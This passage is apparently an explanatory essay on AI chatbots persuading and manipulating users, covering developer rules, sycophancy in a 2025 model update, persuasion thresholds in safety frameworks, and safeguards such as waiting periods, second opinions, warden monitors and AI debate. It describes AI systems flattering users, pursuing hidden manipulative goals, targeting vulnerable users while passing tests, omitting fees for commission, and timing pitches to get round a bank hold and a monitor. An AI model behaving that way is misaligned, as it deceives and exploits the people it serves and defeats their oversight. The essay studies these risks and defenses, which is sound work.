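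Avoiding manipulation is also not among the constitution's seven "hard constraints", which Claude must obey whatever anyone says. Those forbid acts such as helping to build biological weapons or to seize illegitimate control of a society. The omission is reasonable, because Anthropic wants Claude to be able to satisfy every hard constraint by refusing to act, and a chatbot cannot refuse to influence people when any answer influences them a little. But Claude must then use judgement to avoid manipulating people, and a clever operator or a faulty reward might distort that judgement.

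OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. It also discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but the training rewards favoured sycophancy, and OpenAI released a model that broke the rule. Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and mostly list kinds of harmful content.

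None of these rules clearly forbids arguing one side at a customer's request. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 argue for British policies without telling participants whether it was an AI. Many people would mind finding out afterwards that they hadn't been told, so by Anthropic's test this was at least a borderline case. Someone with an openly available model can also train the rules out of it, so the rules protect people mainly when the company running the model wants to keep them in place.

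### Testing for persuasion before release

OpenAI had tested the April 2025 update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy.

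The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval and the model had become too good at winning approval. A test that relies on the same signal as the training has the same blind spot. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when users like the new version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

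The large developers have separate safety frameworks for severe risks, which specify in advance which model abilities would trigger extra precautions. The three best-known frameworks treat persuasion very differently.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would not release a model that still reached the second-highest level after safeguards, and would stop developing one that reached the highest. One of OpenAI's tests compared a model's arguments with human replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political use, and investigations of misuse.

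Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's researchers measure this capability with experiments on people, like the one in which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro covert goals. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind reviews the case that it is safe.

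In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold for them because it considered the ability too poorly understood.

| Framework | Threshold for persuasion | What a high result triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes, with four levels | No release, or no further development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Nothing under the framework |
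| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, for harmful manipulation | A safety review before release |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | None | Nothing under the framework |

Anthropic had a point about how little anyone understood AI persuasion. No experiment has come close to OpenAI's old top level, since about half the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to an AI. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what current models might do, but it requires severe harm on a large scale, so a chatbot that persuaded millions of people to buy slightly worse vacuum cleaners would probably never reach it.

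A high persuasion score is also ambiguous, because a model may change many minds by being right. Developers could instead compare how far the model moves people towards right answers with how far it moves them towards wrong ones, and release it only if it is much more persuasive when it is right. The chatbot that Greubel and colleagues tested on investment funds would not have met this standard.

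An average can hide large effects on a few users. If a model moved 2 percent of users by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average change would be 1 point, too small for most experiments in this field to distinguish from zero. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model that targeted 2 percent of its users, and it scored the same as before the harmful training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training made harmful models look better on these tests without making them much safer with vulnerable users. To detect the harm, testers would have to recruit or simulate vulnerable users and guess which weaknesses to look for.

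Any result also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. A shop that builds a sales assistant on such a model can add its own instructions, memory and training afterwards.

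## Can delay, other people or a second AI protect users?

Tests before release will miss some manipulative chatbots, so safeguards between a chatbot's advice and the user's decision also matter. The user could have to wait before acting, hear from another person, or use a second AI to monitor the chatbot.

### Waiting before deciding

A cooling-off period gives buyers time to change their minds. In the EU, people who buy goods online can usually return them within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide a way to cancel online. American federal rules give buyers three days to cancel many door-to-door sales but don't cover online shopping.

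Few buyers seem to use their right to cancel during a cooling-off period. When the law professor Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed American businesses that had to offer one, they reported very few cancellations. Most buyers may have been content, and some sellers may have pushed less hard because customers could cancel. But to cancel, a buyer has to decide that she made a mistake, and a good persuader will have influenced that judgement too. A compulsory wait before the purchase requires less of her, because the sale lapses if she does nothing.

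How much a wait helps depends on how fast the influence fades. A sense of urgency may be gone by morning. Political persuasion lasts longer. In the study of 19 language models, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. An effect that shrank by 3 percent a day would match that figure, and 65 percent of it would remain after two weeks. Real effects probably shrink fastest at the start, so a two-week wait may remove more than the 35 percent this implies.

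Other kinds of influence hardly fade. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the reduction showed no sign of fading two months later. Sadness at parting from an AI grew over the four weeks of Kirk and colleagues' experiment. A delay therefore weakens whatever people forget, which isn't necessarily what was false or unfair.

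Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but a delay is meant to affect actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that opinions and actions don't change together. Supplying facts about an issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. Nobody knows how quickly the influences that did make people sign wear off.

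A delay also fails if the chatbot keeps talking. Suppose a conversation makes a buyer 12 percentage points more likely to buy, and the effect shrinks by 3 percent a day. After two weeks without contact, 7.8 points remain. If the chatbot mentions the product once a day, and each mention adds half a point that fades at the same rate, the total after two weeks is 13.6 points, so she is more likely to buy than if she had decided immediately. Burtell and Woodside pointed out that an AI can keep checking in indefinitely. A useful delay would therefore have to bar the seller's chatbot from raising the subject until the delay ends.

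### Committing in advance

Some gamblers protect themselves by arranging for others to refuse them. In Britain, a person can register with a scheme called GAMSTOP, and every licensed online gambling company must then turn them away for at least six months, one year or five years. Gamblers cannot cancel early. More than half a million people had registered by 2025.

The effect of self-exclusion is harder to measure, because people who sign up are already trying to stop. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) followed up 113 people who had banned themselves for life from Missouri casinos. Most were gambling less, but half of those who had tried to get back in had succeeded.

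A savings experiment provides better evidence that advance commitments can work. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered randomly chosen customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings target they had set. Only 28 percent accepted, but after a year the average savings of everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group.

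A chatbot user could similarly ask her bank in January to hold any transfer above €20,000 for a week. If a chatbot recommends an investment to her in June, the bank applies the hold whether or not she can judge the advice. Restricting the transfer is safer than blocking a particular chatbot, because she could open another one, just as GAMSTOP users can find unlicensed sites. But she has to anticipate the danger, and most of the bank customers turned the offer down.

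### Asking other people

The law sometimes requires independent advice before an agreement binds someone. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a case about wives who had guaranteed their husbands' business debts, the House of Lords said that a bank should normally get confirmation that a solicitor had explained the risks to the wife in person, without her husband there. This keeps the person most likely to have influenced her out of the meeting, but a chatbot is harder to exclude because she can carry it on her phone.

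A compulsory second opinion offers little protection if the adviser profits from the same decision as the persuader, as Britain's experience with pensions shows. Since 2015, anyone with a guaranteed workplace pension worth more than £30,000 has had to take regulated advice before giving it up for a pension that depends on investments. Almost 8,000 members of the British Steel scheme transferred out around 2017, and the regulator later judged 47 percent of the advice it reviewed unsuitable. Many advisers earned a fee only if the client transferred, and the regulator banned most such fees in 2020.

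People may also prefer a second opinion from another AI to one from a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT-5.5 or a person about how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They liked the AI's advice better, though neither adviser changed how much participants gave.

Sharing a decision among several people helps most when they make different mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for a majority vote to beat individuals: each person must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Suppose a family will invest only if all three members agree, and each has a 30 percent chance of falling for a bad proposal. If their errors are independent, all three fall for it 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

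Now suppose that all three talk to the same chatbot. In 20 percent of cases it finds a story that convinces everyone, and in the rest each person has a 12.5 percent chance of being wrong. Each is still wrong 30 percent of the time overall, but all three are wrong together about 20.2 percent of the time. Adding more family members could not bring this below 20 percent. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves more generally that a group's reliability has a ceiling below 100 percent whenever something its members share might mislead them.

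People's errors are never fully independent, even without a common persuader, because some questions are hard for everyone. According to *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95 percent of questions, compared with the 0.15 percent expected if their errors were independent. Talking made shared errors somewhat more common. Three forecasters on one team, who could see each other's forecasts, were all wrong 1.21 times as often as three from different teams.

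### When one system reaches everyone

An AI that advises many people can make their decisions more alike without anyone intending it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, including how to split money between investments. The chatbot flattered them and gave 63 percent more arguments for the option they were leaning towards than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Advice also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, so some of this agreement was an improvement. But if a husband and wife consult the same assistant, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

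Using different companies' models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

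By a standard formula, if the errors of *n* advisers have an average correlation of *ρ*, the average of their opinions is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or 1.4, independent advisers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At 0.78, asking all three would be equivalent to asking about 1.2 independent advisers. This estimate is too low, because some of the correlation comes from unlikely events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, asking a person who doesn't use AI may help more than asking a third chatbot.

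### A second AI as a filter or a monitor

A second AI could remove persuasive content before the user sees it. *Proactive Defense* (2025) describes a system that lists the fallacies in a text and rewrites it to correct them while keeping all the information. This would work better on advertisements and emails than on advice that persuades mainly with facts. Detection is also unreliable. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise 23 persuasion techniques. On a standard measure that counts both misses and false alarms, its average score across the techniques was 23.7 out of 100.

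Users also can't judge what a filter has removed. The system for repairing deceptive web pages in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) therefore highlights problems and warns people about them, and avoids changing pages silently.

A monitor warns the user without changing the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor they call a warden. It saw only the conversation, whereas Smith and colleagues' notices drew on the adviser's plans. The 120 participants talked with an AI about decisions such as whom to hire and which of three funds to invest in, and some of the AIs had a hidden goal. People did what the manipulative AI wanted 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent of the time with its private advice. In the investment task, the reduction was 45 percentage points.

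When the AI was honest, the warden also reduced how often people made the right decision, by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged an honest adviser's interest in higher expected returns as suspicious and made cautious people more cautious.

The warden's tendency to spoil good decisions matters more if most advisers are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. The warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions in those 50, but spoil about 82 good ones in the other 950. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it would do more good than harm only if more than about one conversation in five were manipulative. This calculation is rough, since some of the spoiled decisions did little damage. For example, when the warden made people wary of sharing a folder, they usually offered the specific files instead. But the calculation suggests turning a monitor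 on for large or irreversible decisions and leaving it off for minor requests, such as recipes.

Warnings can help people who don't notice manipulation themselves. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to flag manipulative AI replies while planning a trip and preparing a presentation, and 80 percent flagged none. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation still reduced the rate at which people followed the AI's slanted recommendations from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. Making people type a response to each warning did not reduce it further.

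### Debate between AIs

A second AI can also argue against the first. The theory behind this is AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs defend different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that AI.

The judge only has to check part of the argument. Suppose the case for an investment rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten. Nobody would check all 1,000 claims at the bottom. But the opposing AI can attack the weakest of the top ten, then the weakest claim supporting that one, then the weakest below that, until the whole dispute depends on something simple that the judge can check, such as the fee printed on page 4.

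Debate works only if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out who wins certain board games. With a single adviser, she could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Real debates may fail if an argument is so tangled that neither side can find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2019 argument by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, and reports that several early experiments found little or no benefit.

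Two newer experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life.

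| Study | What people heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AIs debating | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AIs debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The opposing arguments did more than cancel each other out, since that would have left people about as accurate as before. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's jurors learned nothing from two competing lawyers, but the evidence in that case could be interpreted in any way. In Rahman and colleagues' study, about half of the people who began with the right answer abandoned it when a single adviser argued against it. Carro and colleagues' result is less secure than it looks, because people began below the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing. A debate that merely confused them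 into guessing would also have raised their score.

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgements of several people. Accuracy rose from 43 to 62.5 percent when people voted separately after the debate, but group discussion after a debate did not improve it.

Debaters can win through rhetoric as well as good arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept a debate with a trick only if the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical tricks may have less effect. They also never tested debates in which both sides used tricks, as two debaters trained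 to win presumably would.

A debate is clearly better for a user than one persuasive adviser, but three or four people in ten still chose the wrong answer after a debate. Debate also needs a question that has a right answer. An opponent can expose a false claim about a pension's charges, but no document can settle whether the user would enjoy retirement.

### Trusting the guard

A guard AI also influences people. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden talked people out of good decisions. The models that beat champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests could write a guard's warnings as easily as a seller's pitch. If the user needs a second guard to check the first, she will need a third to check the second, and so on.

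A dishonest second AI could be worse for users than none. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) added a second AI to conversations in which an AI was trying to persuade a person. People changed their minds more when the second AI gave in and less when it held out. A seller could therefore supply a "sceptical" companion that raises a few objections and then agrees.

Using a second AI (a "warden") to protect users doesn't require an endless series of wardens if each can be less capable than the AI it guards against. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, where AI models stood in for users, manipulators succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden provided most of the protection that the stronger one did, though it would itself be a poor manipulator. However, the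 manipulators were ordinary models instructed to persuade, and nobody had trained them to get past a warden.

Giving the guard a narrower job further limits its ability to persuade users. For example, a guard might only compare the fees an assistant quotes with the fund's official document and show one of three fixed messages. Such a guard could persuade users of almost nothing, but it would also miss everything else, including an assistant that quotes the fees correctly but frightens the user about inflation.

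A guard AI with no stake in the user's decision has less reason to steer it. The user might pay a flat fee, so that the guard's owner earns the same whatever she buys. But an honest guard can still be wrong, and a persuader can plan around it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse an adviser that can predict what a client's own AI will recommend. Suppose the client gives both recommendations equal weight, and her AI will suggest investing €20,000. An adviser that wants her to invest €60,000 then recommends €100,000. In their model, the adviser gets exactly what it wants if she always consults her AI or never does. It does worst when it can't tell whether she will consult it. The model assumes that she takes the €100,000 recommendation at face value, which a wary client would not.

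If the second AI that protects users has a different owner, the company selling the first AI can't quietly weaken it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their protective AI on an openly available model, which might eventually run on the user's own device. But separate owners may still use models that fail in the same ways, as the correlated errors suggest, and one company can buy the other.

An outside auditor could check the guard without trusting anything it writes, by running it on several hundred recorded conversations, some honest and some manipulative, and publishing how often it warned in each group. Other people could repeat the count, which would end the regress. The audit would not cover later updates to the guard, or kinds of manipulation that the auditor had not thought to include.

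### A large investment, step by step

Suppose a man of 61 has sold a flat and asks his AI assistant what to do with €150,000. The assistant's operator earns a commission on a fund that charges 2.5 percent a year and locks up the money for ten years. A similar fund charges 0.3 percent. If both earn 5 percent a year before charges, after ten years he would have about €192,000 in the first fund and €237,000 in the cheaper one.

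In January, a user asked his bank to hold large transfers for a week and to let his sister object to them. This is his earliest protection, but it doesn't protect him during his conversation with an AI assistant in June, when the assistant truthfully tells him that a fund has beaten inflation for eight years.

A monitor from another company follows the conversation and warns him that the assistant has not mentioned charges. He might ignore the warning, as nearly a third of people ignored the warden. The warning might also scare him off investing altogether, which could cost him more than the charges.

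He then asks a different AI to argue for the cheaper fund while his assistant replies. He learns little from their disagreement, because two AIs can give different advice without any intention to mislead. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models the same table of pension products, and one recommended riskier portfolios than the other. The debate helps him when the opponent points to the annual charge, which he can check in the fund's official document. If he had asked how much risk would suit him, the opponent could not have pointed to anything so easy to check.

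If he decides to buy anyway, the bank holds the money for a week, and his sense of urgency may pass. He needs the hold because the EU's 14-day right to cancel doesn't cover investments whose price moves with the market. During that week the assistant could keep sending him encouraging news about the fund, unless the law or his settings prevent it.

His sister has not spoken to the assistant, so she is the most likely to make different mistakes from his. She loses that advantage if he forwards her the assistant's summary or she pastes the proposal into the same assistant. She should read the fund's document instead, and a fixed-fee adviser could also read it for a few hundred euros. Unlike the monitor, she can refuse the transfer even if he is completely convinced.

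The assistant's best strategy would have been to suggest that he remove the hold some weeks before it mentioned the fund, on the grounds that he could then act quickly when an opportunity came up. The bank should therefore also make him wait a week to remove the hold, and tell his sister that he has asked to remove it.
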